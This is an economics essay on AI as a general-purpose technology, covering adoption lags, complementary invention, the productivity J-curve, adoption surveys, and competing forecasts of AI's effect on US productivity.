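When a patient arrives at an emergency department with a possible heart attack, doctors can choose between two tests. Cardiac catheterisation, in which a cardiologist passes an instrument into the heart's arteries, gives a definitive answer and costs about $28,000. The cardiologist can also treat a blockage during the same procedure. A stress test costs about $4,000 but is less accurate, and patients who test positive still need catheterisation.

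Mullainathan and Obermeyer built a model from 246,265 emergency visits to a large hospital, and it predicted who needed treatment much better than the doctors did. Doctors were testing many low-risk patients and failing to test many high-risk ones. With the model, the hospital could get better results from the same number of tests.

The hospital has to invent several things of its own before it can benefit. It needs a way to get a patient's records to the model within minutes, even if they sit in several computer systems. Managers have to decide whether a nurse can order a test based on a prediction or has to wait for a doctor. The catheterisation team may need different staffing, and doctors need training in when to overrule the model. Lawyers and insurers have to settle who is liable if the model rates a patient as low-risk, a doctor sends the patient home, and the patient then has a heart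 attack.

The hardest change may be in who makes the decisions. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb illustrate this in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies* with rough payoffs for the same hospital. Doctors weigh the patient's health, valued at $150,000, against the cost of the tests, while administrators weigh a profit of $20,000 on each heart attack detected against small losses on stress tests and unnecessary catheterisations.

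| Risk of heart attack | Who is choosing | Send home | Stress test first | Straight to catheterisation |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 15% | Doctors | $127,500 | $135,915 | $122,000 |
| 15% | Administrators | $0 | $1,808 | $1,725 |
| 50% | Doctors | $75,000 | $125,450 | $122,000 |
| 50% | Administrators | $0 | $8,558 | $9,250 |

Without a good model, a typical patient appears to have a 15 percent risk, and administrators and doctors both prefer a stress test. A better model might separate patients with almost no risk from those with a 50 percent risk. For the patients at 50 percent, administrators want to skip the stress test, but doctors still want to do it. Given these payoffs, the two groups disagree about all patients with risks between roughly 20 and 60 percent.

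Administrators could stop offering stress tests, and doctors would then choose catheterisation over sending the patient home. But doctors would probably resist, and a regulator might step in. The hospital might have to win doctors over by changing its billing or giving them more protection from lawsuits. Agrawal and colleagues warn that administrators may prefer to do without the model, even though it would help patients. If nobody uses the model, it may also never get the data needed to make it accurate enough for doctors and administrators to agree again.

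Hospitals that adopted electronic medical records show how costly this kind of adjustment can be. Dranove and colleagues found that larger hospitals and those in cities with many health IT workers were more likely to cut their costs, but only after several years. Hospitals without such workers nearby still had substantially higher costs and little benefit six years after adoption.

### Improving a task or redesigning the system

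Many companies avoid these conflicts by using AI inside an existing process. Banks, for example, use it to detect fraud. Detection has improved, but the rest of the bank works much as before, as in an early electrified factory that replaced its steam engine with a single motor. Agrawal and colleagues contrast this approach with that of Google, Facebook and Amazon, which could change their workflows and products around better predictions.

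A company can also redesign its work around a model it bought. Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, describes how the consultancy KPMG adopted an AI assistant that the software company SAP sells to anyone, including KPMG's competitors. KPMG gave it 200,000 pages of internal documents on how its consultants had moved clients from one software system to another. Much of the work was choosing which of three million documents to include. Coding errors fell by half, and consultants reported saving about 90 minutes a day. The example comes from a collection of successes, so it doesn't show what results are typical.

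Castellacci classes this as co-invention, which economists also call complementary invention, because the firm invented a use for a technology, not the technology itself. Nobody knows how common co-invention is. The US government's inventory lists 3,611 AI applications in federal agencies but does not record whether each use is new. Of the 1,140 applications that Castellacci could classify by purpose and type of technology, 72 percent were meant to improve efficiency and only 6 percent to serve the public better.

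Bresnahan, Greenstein and Yin (2025), in *New Economic Forces Behind the Value Distribution of Innovation*, find that incremental co-invention is spread widely across regions, industries and firms, while success with novel co-invention is rare but creates the most value overall. The number of companies that use AI is therefore a poor measure of how much they gain from it.

The internet also spread unevenly. Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein studied 86,879 American workplaces in 2000 and found that those in big cities were more likely to have complex systems for managing customers or resources, but somewhat less likely to have email and web browsing. Agrawal and colleagues explain that remote firms gained most from cheap communication, while complex systems needed expertise that was easier to find in cities. Chatbots may likewise spread quickly to small firms that could not redesign their operations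 around AI.

### Bresnahan's paths out of narrow use

In *What innovation paths for AI to become a GPT?* (GPT here means general-purpose technology), Bresnahan (2024) argues that the early commercial uses of AI were extremely profitable but narrow. His earlier *Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Aggregate Growth Prospects* (2021) names two that had reached a large scale: user interfaces and matching consumers with products. Comparable uses throughout the economy would cause a growth boom. But the early successes came where companies did not first have to rebuild their operations around digital data. Every path to wider use that Bresnahan examines requires this digital transformation.

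Errors also kept the early uses narrow. In a panel discussion published as Technology Policy Institute's *The Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Bresnahan pointed out that AI's predictions are statistical and will sometimes be wrong, so the valuable early uses were those with low stakes. If Amazon recommends four products that a customer doesn't want, the customer ignores them. In most other businesses, somebody has to invent a way to make mistakes less harmful. The economist Carol Corrado gave the example of customer support, where developers train a model to answer from product manuals and to pass a question to a human expert when it finds no answer.

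As of the August 2024 panel, Bresnahan saw two ways to make AI easier to adopt. One was to let more people use each application, as the graphical interface had done for personal computers in the 1990s. The other was to build AI into the business software companies already buy, so they would need fewer specialists of their own.

Both paths have since opened. People can now direct general-purpose models in ordinary language, and KPMG bought its assistant from the supplier of its business software. Agents, which carry out whole jobs rather than just make single predictions, have opened a third path, although they still fail at most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

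Digital transformation has become easier but is still necessary. A model can read scanned contracts and customers' letters that older software could not use, which makes it cheaper to organize a company's records. It cannot learn from a conversation nobody recorded or a file it has no permission to open. Users must also still find ways to limit the harm from errors, which becomes more important as agents act on their own.

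### The productivity J-curve

Redesigning a business uses labour and equipment long before it pays off, and the accounts usually leave out what the redesign creates. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, explain how this distorts measured productivity. The growth accounting that Crafts applied to steam treats the growth of total factor productivity, g_A, as a remainder:

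g_A = g_Y − s_K g_K − s_N g_N

Here g_Y, g_K and g_N are the growth rates of output, capital and labour, and s_K and s_N are the shares of output paid to capital and labour. Trained staff and new procedures are a kind of capital, because they stay useful for years. But statisticians mostly leave them out of output when a firm creates them and out of capital when it uses them.

Suppose a firm normally turns 100 units of input into 100 units of output. For four years it diverts 5 units of input a year to redesign. Each diverted unit creates one unit of unrecorded capital, which adds 0.1 units to output in every later year.

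| Year | Recorded output | Unrecorded investment | Unrecorded capital's contribution | Measured productivity | Corrected productivity |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 1 |
| 1 | 95 | 5 | 0 | 0.950 | 1 |
| 2 | 95.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.955 | 1 |
| 3 | 96 | 5 | 1 | 0.960 | 1 |
| 4 | 96.5 | 5 | 1.5 | 0.965 | 1 |
| 5 | 102 | 0 | 2 | 1.020 | 1 |

Measured productivity is recorded output divided by the 100 recorded units of input. The corrected figure adds new unrecorded capital to output and the contribution of existing unrecorded capital to inputs, so in year 4 it is (96.5 + 5) / (100 + 1.5) = 1. The firm is equally productive throughout, but its measured productivity slumps and then jumps by almost 6 percent. If the technology also makes the firm more productive, the corrected figure rises too. Once investment and capital settle into a steady pattern, the error in measured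 growth disappears, even if the firm keeps making unrecorded investments.

A slump may be a failure rather than an investment. If the redesign had failed, recorded output would have been 95 in each of the four years, which is hard to tell apart from the figures in the table. Managers and economists can therefore use the J-curve to excuse a failure for years.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues use share prices to estimate the missing capital. If a company buys $1 million of computers and its market value rises by $3 million, they attribute much of the difference to training, new procedures and other unrecorded assets that came with the computers. The method works only if investors value companies correctly. During a boom in AI shares, investors' optimism could inflate the estimate.

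The published version, *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), estimates that US total factor productivity was 15.9 percent above the official level at the end of 2017, after adjusting for unrecorded capital related to computer hardware and software. The gap was 11.3 percent at the end of 2004, so the adjustment adds about 0.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth between those dates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found large effects for software and small but growing ones for AI.

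### Losses and gains in American factories

The losses can also be real. For *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the US Census Bureau on surveys of AI use in manufacturing in 2017 and 2021. The surveys predate generative AI, so they covered uses such as machine vision, equipment maintenance and sales forecasting. By 2021 about 23 percent of factories used AI in some form.

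Factories that used more AI were less productive at first, but the estimated loss depends heavily on the method. After accounting for size, industry, management, other software and many other factors, an increase of one standard deviation in AI use was associated with 1.3 percent lower total factor productivity. Comparing the same firms in 2012 and 2017 gives a loss of about 2 percent.

A third method gives a loss of 44 percent. It uses plant managers' answers about whether a lack of AI expertise held them back, so it reflects factories that adopted AI because they happened to have the expertise. These factories make up about 3 percent of the sample and had less digital information than average. The method also implies a profit loss of about $11 million, as much as the average factory earns. That is hard to believe, and the estimates would be wrong if factories with AI expertise differ in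 other ways that affect productivity. The three methods' estimates differ much more in size than in direction.

McElheran and colleagues also found physical signs of disruption in factories that adopted AI, which held more unfinished goods, bought more robots and cut their workforce. Factories at least 25 years old lost the most, partly because they gave up management practices that had worked, such as reviewing performance figures with frontline workers and making sure that everyone knew the production targets. Abandoning these practices could account for about half of the older factories' loss.

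Firms that used AI in production by 2017 and were still in the data in 2021 grew faster in employment, sales and output per worker. This fits the rising part of the J-curve, but the comparison leaves out firms that failed, so the gains look larger than an average adopter could expect. Firms that aimed to expand into new markets had smaller early losses, perhaps because they could spread the cost of redesign over growing sales.

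### Data, standards and licences

How much a firm can gain from AI depends partly on its industry. Zeng, Wang and Sun (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity*, studied more than 3,000 listed Chinese companies from 2016 to 2022. They measured a technical field's readiness by how often its patents also fell into AI categories, and a company's AI capability from its annual reports, hiring and assets. AI capability raised productivity more in readier fields and could lower it in unready ones. In their main estimates, the difference between the least and most ready fields was small, at 2 to 3 percent of a standard deviation. It was 10 to 20 times larger when they used regional AI policies to isolate the effect.

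Companies gained when their existing fields became readier for deep learning, but not when they moved into readier fields. Zeng and colleagues therefore advise companies in unready fields to wait. Waiting may be sensible for one company, but if they all wait, nobody in the industry builds the data and tools that the others could use. University research can fill part of this gap, and they think it was the main source of the improvement in readiness in their data.

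Shared data can also make an industry more ready to use deep learning. Corrado pointed out on the Technology Policy Institute panel that a company can copy a competitor's AI technique almost for free but has to collect the data again, at great expense. Lenders partly solved this problem by sharing borrowers' records through credit scoring. In the used-car market, Carfax linked public accident records to each car's identification number. Both depended on an identifier that everyone used. Without one, a hospital may be unable to tell whether two records belong to the same patient.

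Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, in *Old Moats for New Models*, suspect that the bottlenecks in sectors such as farming, construction and finance come more from incentives and adjustment costs than from technology. The 2021 survey of American factory managers partly supports this. In it, 43 percent named cost as a barrier to AI, 28 percent named difficulty finding a use for it, and 12 percent named a lack of expertise. Only about 1 percent named uncertainty about regulation or industry standards.

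Regulation matters much more in professions where the law reserves decisions for licensed people. Suppose a doctor spends 20 minutes on each patient, 12 of them on paperwork. An AI system that did all the paperwork would let the doctor see two and a half times as many patients. A better model could not raise that number further while the law required the doctor to spend the other 8 minutes examining the patient and deciding on treatment.

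Licences are also useful because they make a qualified person answerable for mistakes. A hospital that wanted to remove the doctor from a decision would need another way to assign responsibility. The panellists expected AI to threaten highly paid work, such as medical diagnosis and accounting, more than earlier automation had. Resistance may be unusually effective here because many of these workers belong to professions with a say in their own rules, which factory workers seldom had.

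### Will AI shorten the lag?

There are good reasons to expect a shorter delay than with electricity or computers. Users need little new equipment and can give instructions in ordinary language. A Conference Board survey that Corrado described found that about 60 percent of office workers had tried generative AI for work by July 2023, seven months after ChatGPT's release. Companies also began to decide faster whether to buy. Michael Rosenbaum, whose company sells AI predictions to employers, told the same panel that the time from finding an interested customer to signing a contract had fallen from eight months in 2022 to 64 days by 2024.

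The strongest reason for optimism is that AI can do some of the complementary invention itself, whereas electric motors could not redesign the factories that used them. An agent could map a company's procedures, write the software that connects its databases and draft training material. It could also have made a first selection from KPMG's three million documents. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, compares the AI he expects to "a country of geniuses", with millions of agents able to carry out projects independently.

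The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* objects that new ideas will still face barriers to implementation. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly that adoption lags far behind what the technology can do, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because people, organisations and institutions can change only so fast. Baily and colleagues draw a similar lesson from history.

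Both sides can be right about different parts of the process. Suppose a company's redesign takes five years, two for software and data and three for negotiation, approval and training. If AI makes the technical work ten times faster, the total falls to 3.2 years. Even if the technical work took no time, the company would need three years.

Users wait partly because they need evidence that a system is reliable. Corrado described how Siemens automated adjustments to factory machines. At first the software only recommended a change, and a person decided whether to make it. Siemens compared the recommendations with the person's decisions over several years, and let the software decide after its recommendations had proved right 99.9 percent of the time. By the same arithmetic as for driverless cars, showing that a system is wrong less than once in 1,000 decisions takes about 3,000 decisions in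 a row without an error. At ten decisions a day, that takes 300 days, however intelligent the system is. Simulation can shorten the wait only if the company trusts the simulator.

New companies can avoid much of the delay because they have no old system to dismantle. Japan's small workshops electrified quickly for this reason, and McElheran and colleagues found that younger manufacturers coped better with AI. The lag is therefore likely to be shortest where a newcomer can design a business around AI, check the results easily and take customers from established firms. Software and online services come closest to meeting these conditions. A new hospital would start without old procedures, but it would need the same licences as existing ones, and its doctors would have the same legal duties.

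## Adoption, invention and productivity so far

If AI is spreading as a general-purpose technology, more firms should be using it, its users should be inventing more, and output per hour should eventually rise. The evidence is strong for use but patchier for invention, and economists disagree about whether AI has raised national productivity.

### How many firms and workers use AI

About 18 percent of US firms used AI at the end of 2025, according to Census Bureau data in Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy*. Gowder, who summarises Allen's note, adds that over 20 percent of firms expected to use it in the first half of 2026. Across surveys, the figures range from 13 to 88 percent, depending on what each one counts:

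| Survey | Date | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Census Bureau | March 2026 | US firms that use AI | 17% |
| Census Bureau | Late 2025 | The same, weighted by number of employees | 32% |
| Central banks and a university | November 2025 to January 2026 | Businesses in four countries that use AI | 69% |
| McKinsey | November 2025 | Firms that use AI, mostly large ones | 88% |
| Gallup | End of 2025 | US workers who have used AI at work | 50% |
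| Gallup | End of 2025 | US workers who use AI daily | 13% |
| Pew | September 2025 | US workers who use AI for some of their work | 21% |

Most of these figures appear in the review by Baily and colleagues. The weighted figure comes from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026). The four-country figure, based on nearly 6,000 senior executives, comes from American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

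Much of the disagreement comes from firm size. Suppose an economy has 90 firms with 10 workers each and 10 firms with 90 workers each, and nine of the small firms and eight of the large ones use AI. Then 17 percent of firms use AI, but those firms employ 45 percent of all workers. A survey of only the large firms would give an adoption rate of 80 percent.

Surveys of workers also pick up use that managers may not know about or count. In late 2025, workers used generative AI for their own tasks in 23 percent of firms, but only 18 percent of firms were counted as users. The Census Bureau also changed its method in late 2025, so earlier and later figures may not be directly comparable.

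AI adoption varies widely by sector. Syverson (2026), in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, finds it highest in information, finance and professional services, and lowest in mining, construction, and hotels and restaurants. In May 2026, 31 percent of job postings in the information sector mentioned AI skills, up from 10 percent in 2021. The average across all sectors was 7 percent.

Whether firms use AI at all is a weak guide to how much work it does. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed executives at US firms and call adoption "widespread but shallow". Korinek and colleagues estimate that about 14 percent of work consists of tasks for which people already make significant use of Anthropic's Claude. They assume that AI takes part in a tenth of the individual cases, such as one contract review out of ten, which gives a rough estimate of 1.4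 percent of all work. The tenth is a judgement, but the true share would have to be more than three times as high for AI to take part in even 5 percent of US work.

Heavy use is growing quickly. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examines usage records from ChatGPT Enterprise, the version OpenAI sells to large organisations. The product's text output rose sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among firms that were already customers in June 2025, it rose almost fourfold, so about half of the growth came from existing customers using the product more. Early-career workers sent many more messages than senior ones. Uses included writing, research, data analysis, legal work and finance.

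All five authors are OpenAI employees or paid contractors, and the data cover only OpenAI's customers. Among listed US companies, those customers are larger and spend more on research than other firms, as expected if adoption is easiest for firms that can afford complementary invention. More text also doesn't necessarily mean more work done, since a newer model may give a longer answer to the same question.

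### What AI could be used for

Unlike adoption surveys, which measure current use, exposure studies estimate how widely AI could be used. In a 2024 study, Eloundou and colleagues used ratings from people and a language model to identify the tasks in each occupation that AI could help complete in half the time or less without loss of quality. With a simple chat interface, only 1.8 percent of jobs had more than half of their tasks affected. The figure was just over 46 percent when the study included additional software that developers had built or were likely to build, so most of the potential depended on complementary inventions.

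Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, used records of actual use instead of predictions. They took 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot from the first nine months of 2024 and matched each to a list of 332 work activities. An occupation's score is

a = Σ w × c × s, summed over the activities that people commonly use Copilot for

where w is the activity's importance to the occupation, c is the share of conversations in which Copilot completed the task, and s is the share in which it could help with at least a moderate part of the activity. Take an invented clerk whose job is half writing, 30 percent data analysis and 20 percent moving boxes. If c and s are 0.9 and 0.6 for writing and 0.7 and 0.4 for analysis, the score is 0.27 + 0.08 + 0, or about 0.35.

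The scores agree fairly well with the earlier predictions (correlation 0.73), though the predictions underestimated AI's relevance to proofreaders and software developers. Scores are only weakly related to wages. Nearly every occupation overlaps somewhat with what people use Copilot for, because most jobs involve finding, writing or explaining information. Use also became more varied, as the number of user goals that made up three quarters of all activity rose from 20 to 28 in nine months.

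The scores are better for ranking occupations than for predicting how much work will change, because they depend on the threshold chosen for common use. They are also based on a free chatbot from 2024, before agents could carry out long tasks, so they probably understate what AI can now do. Baily and colleagues also cite a warning that exposure estimates in general are very sensitive to their assumptions.

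Neither measure shows whether AI is more general than other new technologies. Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis (2023) used online job postings to test this. A technology that most sectors need should appear in postings from many industries, and one that helps its users invent should appear in postings for research jobs outside the industry that supplies it. Patents can show similar patterns, but their citations take years to accumulate, while employers advertise for a skill as soon as they want it. Of the emerging technologies they compared, a cluster of machine learning and related data-science skills looked relatively likely to be a general-purpose technology.

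This is better evidence than a rising adoption figure because it compares AI with competitors that also had enthusiastic backers. But a job posting shows only that a firm wants to try a technology. The test also predates ChatGPT, and a company whose staff can direct a model in ordinary language may use AI heavily without advertising for specialists.

### Patents, papers and medicines

The US patent office's index of AI-related patents began to climb in 2018 and has been about 50 percent higher since 2019. The increase was larger in areas close to generative AI, such as language and vision. Baily and colleagues connect the rise to the publication of the transformer in 2017. This is doubtful because a patent usually takes about two years to issue, so most of the patents issued in 2018 came from applications filed before the transformer was published.

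Patents on AI are also weak evidence of innovation spawning, since they mainly cover improvements to the technology itself. A chemist who finds a new coating using a neural network may not mention the network in the patent. Data on what AI's users have invented would be better evidence.

Usage data and companies' calls with investors show that researchers use AI, but not whether it helps them discover more. Programmers and mathematicians account for the largest share of Claude conversations relative to their numbers of any occupational group, with scientists close behind. Since 2023, about 60 listed companies per quarter have mentioned AI in connection with research or discovery on their investor calls.

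In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026), Hao and colleagues examined about 41 million scientific papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. Much of this gap may exist because productive scientists with well-funded laboratories adopt new tools first. AI-based research also covered a roughly 5 percent narrower range of topics, probably because researchers moved towards questions with plenty of data.

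Direct measurements of research productivity are scarce, and the best-known one has been discredited. A 2024 paper reported that materials scientists using an AI tool discovered 44 percent more materials. In May 2025 MIT, where its author had been a student, announced that it had no confidence in the data or the results. The clearest successes are the mathematical proofs of autumn 2026, but these may not carry over to experimental fields, because a proof needs no laboratory and a computer can check it.

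AI has had mixed results in drug development, where laboratory work is still needed. Jayatunga and colleagues counted the AI-discovered drugs that had completed clinical trials by the end of 2023. In the first phase, which mainly tests safety, 21 of 24 succeeded, well above the industry's usual rate. In the second phase, which looks for signs that the drug works, 4 of 10 succeeded, which is about normal. AI may therefore have become good at designing molecules that the body tolerates without becoming better at choosing which biological target to act on. But ten drugs in the second phase are too few to rule out even a large improvement.

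Rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring whose target and molecule both came from AI, is one of the more encouraging cases. In a 71-patient trial published in 2025, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres over 12 weeks in the highest-dose group and fell by 20 millilitres in the placebo group. AI shortened the search for the molecule but not the 12 weeks needed to measure this effect, and longer trials are needed to show whether the drug helps patients live longer.

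### What faster invention would do to growth

An invention in the method of invention affects growth through the supply of new ideas. A common way to model this, which Korinek and colleagues also use, is

growth rate of technology = k × R / A^β

Here R is the amount of research, A is the level of technology, measured as total factor productivity, and k is a constant. β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. In 2020, Bloom and colleagues estimated that β is about 3.1 for the US economy. At that value, research must grow about 3.1 percent a year for technology to grow at a steady 1 percent.

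If AI permanently doubled the amount of effective research, growth in technology would jump from 1 to 2 percent a year, then slow because each advance makes the next one harder. Growth would fall to about 1.6 percent after ten years and eventually return to 1 percent. Technology would be about 8 percent above its old path after ten years and 25 percent above it in the long run. To keep growth at 2 percent, research would have to grow by 6.2 percent every year. A one-time improvement in AI would therefore raise growth only temporarily, as a better microscope would, but continuing improvement could raise growth for as long as it lasts.

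Physical work limits how far AI can increase research. Suppose that half of research consists of thinking, coding and writing and the other half of experiments, and that one is a poor substitute for the other. With the degree of substitution that Korinek and colleagues assume between tasks in the economy as a whole, total research is

1 / (0.5/c + 0.5/p)

where c and p are the amounts of mental and physical work compared with today. If AI increases the mental work tenfold and the number of experiments stays the same, research increases by a factor of only 1.8. Even unlimited mental work could not more than double it.

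For this reason, Korinek and colleagues find that faster research adds well under 1 percent to labour productivity by 2030, even in their most extreme scenario. They consider this a probable lower bound because their model leaves out some of the ways research and automation could speed each other up. It also leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which could increase the number of experiments. AI could also help by choosing better experiments, so that a laboratory learns more from the same number. This would help more in chemistry than in medicine, where researchers must wait for a patient's disease to progress.

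### Has AI raised productivity yet?

US output per hour grew by about 1.5 percent a year in the 2010s and has grown by about 2.2 percent a year since mid-2022. Syverson calculates that if the faster rate lasted a decade, output per person would be 7 percent higher than otherwise. Earlier general-purpose technologies raised growth above 2.5 percent for a decade or longer.

In their November 2026 staff paper for the Federal Reserve, Carollo and colleagues conclude that AI has had a small effect on national productivity so far and that the recent pickup mostly has older causes. The faster growth began before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when spending on AI was still tiny compared with the economy. Syverson suggests that the pandemic may have raised productivity because more people changed jobs and started businesses, which can move workers to more productive firms. That explanation fits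 the timing better than AI does.

The adoption figures also suggest a small effect. If AI is used in 1.4 percent of work, makes that work 35 to 57 percent more productive, and labour receives 60 percent of income, the total gain so far is 0.25 to 0.38 percent. Spread over the three and a half years from ChatGPT's release to mid-2026, that is about 0.1 percentage points a year, a seventh of the acceleration. The gain could be larger if AI also raised productivity in ways this calculation leaves out, such as by helping firms invent new products.

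Comparisons between industries suggest a slightly larger role for AI. Sectors that use it more have increased their contribution to growth by more, but Syverson cannot rule out that this is due to chance. The relationship would be more than twice as strong without retail, which sped up a lot with little AI. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, likewise find that industries with more AI have seen faster productivity growth, but that AI explains little of the national shift. A few industries account for most of the gains.

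The information sector, which includes software publishers, is one of the most likely places to see an effect. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) shows that productivity there has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived, and much faster than in the whole economy. Because the sector adopted AI heavily, these early gains are consistent with AI being the cause. They are still far from the simultaneous gains across industries that followed factory electrification.

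### Why another study finds a large contribution

Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, conclude instead that AI is already having a material effect on official US productivity figures. Output per hour grew by an average of 2 percent a year between 2017 and 2024, 1.2 percentage points faster than between 2012 and 2017. Software products and research on software contributed half of the growth and half of the acceleration.

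The study divides the economy into an upstream part, which produces innovations such as software, and a downstream part, which uses them to make everything else. AI can raise productivity upstream by helping programmers write more software per hour. Downstream firms then install more software, which national accounts treat as capital. In simplified form:

growth in output per hour = (upstream share × upstream productivity growth) + (software's share of income × growth in software per hour) + other causes

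As an invented example, suppose the upstream part makes up 5 percent of the economy and becomes 4 percent more productive each year, which adds 0.2 percentage points to annual growth. If software earns 8 percent of national income and the amount of software per hour worked grows by 5 percent a year, that adds another 0.4 points. The method can therefore find a large effect that other methods miss. An economist who looks for AI only in the total factor productivity of banks or shops will not count the 0.4 points, because they appear as investment.

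The two studies also differ in what they count. Carollo and colleagues ask whether the spread of generative AI can explain when productivity picked up. Bontadini and colleagues start in 2017, when machine learning was already in wide commercial use, and their figures of 50 percent cover all software, including payroll programs and databases that contain no AI.

The same figures give reason for caution about crediting AI. Software accounts for half of the 2 percent growth, or 1 point, and half of the 1.2-point acceleration, or 0.6 points, so it must have contributed about 0.4 points a year before 2017. Growth was then about 0.8 percent, so software's share was also about half. Its contribution has more than doubled, but so has the contribution of everything else. AI could be behind much of the increase in software's contribution, but so could cloud computing or the shift to remote work during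 the pandemic.

The studies are therefore compatible. Software, some of it based on deep learning, has probably supported productivity growth since the late 2010s, while generative AI came too late and is still used for too little work to explain most of the recent pickup. The evidence that generative AI raises productivity could strengthen quickly as new data arrive. The economist Alex Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, had seen no effect in the national figures, but changed this view in March 2026 after a large upward revision. Unrecorded investment in training and reorganisation may also be making measured productivity too low, as the J-curve implies.

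### One formula, two forecasts

Many forecasts of AI's effect on productivity use the same simple formula:

productivity gain = share of the economy affected × average cost saving

If AI affects a tenth of the economy and makes that tenth 20 percent cheaper to produce, the economy as a whole needs 2 percent fewer resources for the same output. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two influential forecasts from 2024, one by Daron Acemoglu and one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. Both multiply the share of the economy affected by the average cost saving. They calculate the share affected by multiplying the share of tasks that AI could do by the share of those tasks that are profitable to automate. They calculate the average cost saving by multiplying the saving on labour by labour's share of the cost.

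The table starts with Acemoglu's assumptions and replaces them one at a time with those of Aghion and Bunel:

| Assumption | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ten-year gain after the change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting point | – | – | 0.66% |
| Tasks that AI could do | 20% | 60% | 1.99% |
| Share of these that are profitable | 23% | 50% | 4.33% |
| Saving on labour | 27% | 40% | 6.42% |
| Labour's share of the cost | 53.5% | 57% | 6.84% |

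Acemoglu assumes that AI will affect 4.6 percent of the economy and cut costs there by 14.4 percent, which would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over ten years. Aghion and Bunel assume 30 percent and 22.8 percent, which would add 0.68 points a year. Most of this tenfold gap comes from the share of the economy affected, which is about 6.5 times larger in Aghion and Bunel's forecast, while the cost saving is about 1.6 times larger.

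The share of tasks that are profitable to automate is the assumption most likely to be out of date. Acemoglu took the 23 percent figure from a study of computer vision that included the cost of building a separate system for each use. A general-purpose model spreads that cost over many users, and the price of a given level of performance has been falling 5- to 10-fold a year. This favours the higher forecast, unless the remaining tasks are unprofitable because of the cost of errors or reorganisation rather than the price of AI.

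Acemoglu's 27 percent is the average of two early experiments, one on writing (40 percent) and one on customer support (14 percent). Both tested assistants that helped a person with a short task. Agents that complete a whole job could save more, but we can't infer from either experiment how much companies would save on work that is harder to check. The formula also covers only existing tasks. It would have counted the coal that factories saved by electrifying, but not the products that electricity made possible.

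### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues apply a similar approach to the years up to 2030, presenting scenarios without assigning them probabilities. Their paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, part of the company that makes Claude, so its sponsor has a stake in how people see AI's prospects. Outside economists, including Acemoglu, commented on a draft, but Anthropic did not ask them to endorse the conclusions.

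| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Share of work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those cases in which people use it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain in each case | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Gain in total factor productivity | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| Output compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

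For the substantial scenario, the formula gives 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 × 0.60 = 3.2 percent, close to the full model's 3.1 percent. The 0.45 is a 57 percent gain in logarithmic form (ln 1.57), and the 0.60 is labour's share of income before AI. Output rises by more than total factor productivity because AI makes capital more profitable, so investors supply more of it.

AI would be involved in 4 percent of all work in the modest scenario, 12 percent in the substantial one and 30 percent in the extreme one, compared with about 1.4 percent in mid-2026. The modest scenario requires roughly a threefold increase in less than four years, which looks easy to reach given how fast existing customers have increased their use. The extreme scenario requires more than a twentyfold increase and much larger gains from each use. In that scenario, economic growth would reach about 15 percent a year, and nearly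 one in five workers in office and professional jobs would be unemployed.

The productivity gain per case is uncertain. Field trials and studies of leading firms suggest 35 to 57 percent, but an estimate from Claude conversations implies that AI makes people about five times as productive. Such estimates may leave out the time people spend checking and correcting the result, and people probably bring AI the tasks it does best.

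Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that some reviewers thought the extreme scenario was more of a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one already fell short of the data. More than one argued that the model understates how much AI could speed up technological progress. The model also leaves out the demand created by building data centres. In a survey of 10,980 American adults, the median answers implied an economy close to the substantial scenario. The survey is evidence of what the public expects, but most respondents have no special knowledge of how quickly firms adopt technology.

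### Checking costs and human needs

In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey (2026) doubts that AI will match even the short computer boom. He argues that spreadsheets and search engines sped up calculation and search without inventing arithmetic or sources, whereas AI produces the work itself and can be wrong in ways that look plausible. Someone accountable for the result must check it, which takes the same expertise that AI was supposed to replace. Frey calls this the "verification tax". In April 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell had to answer for invented citations that opposing lawyers had found in a court filing.

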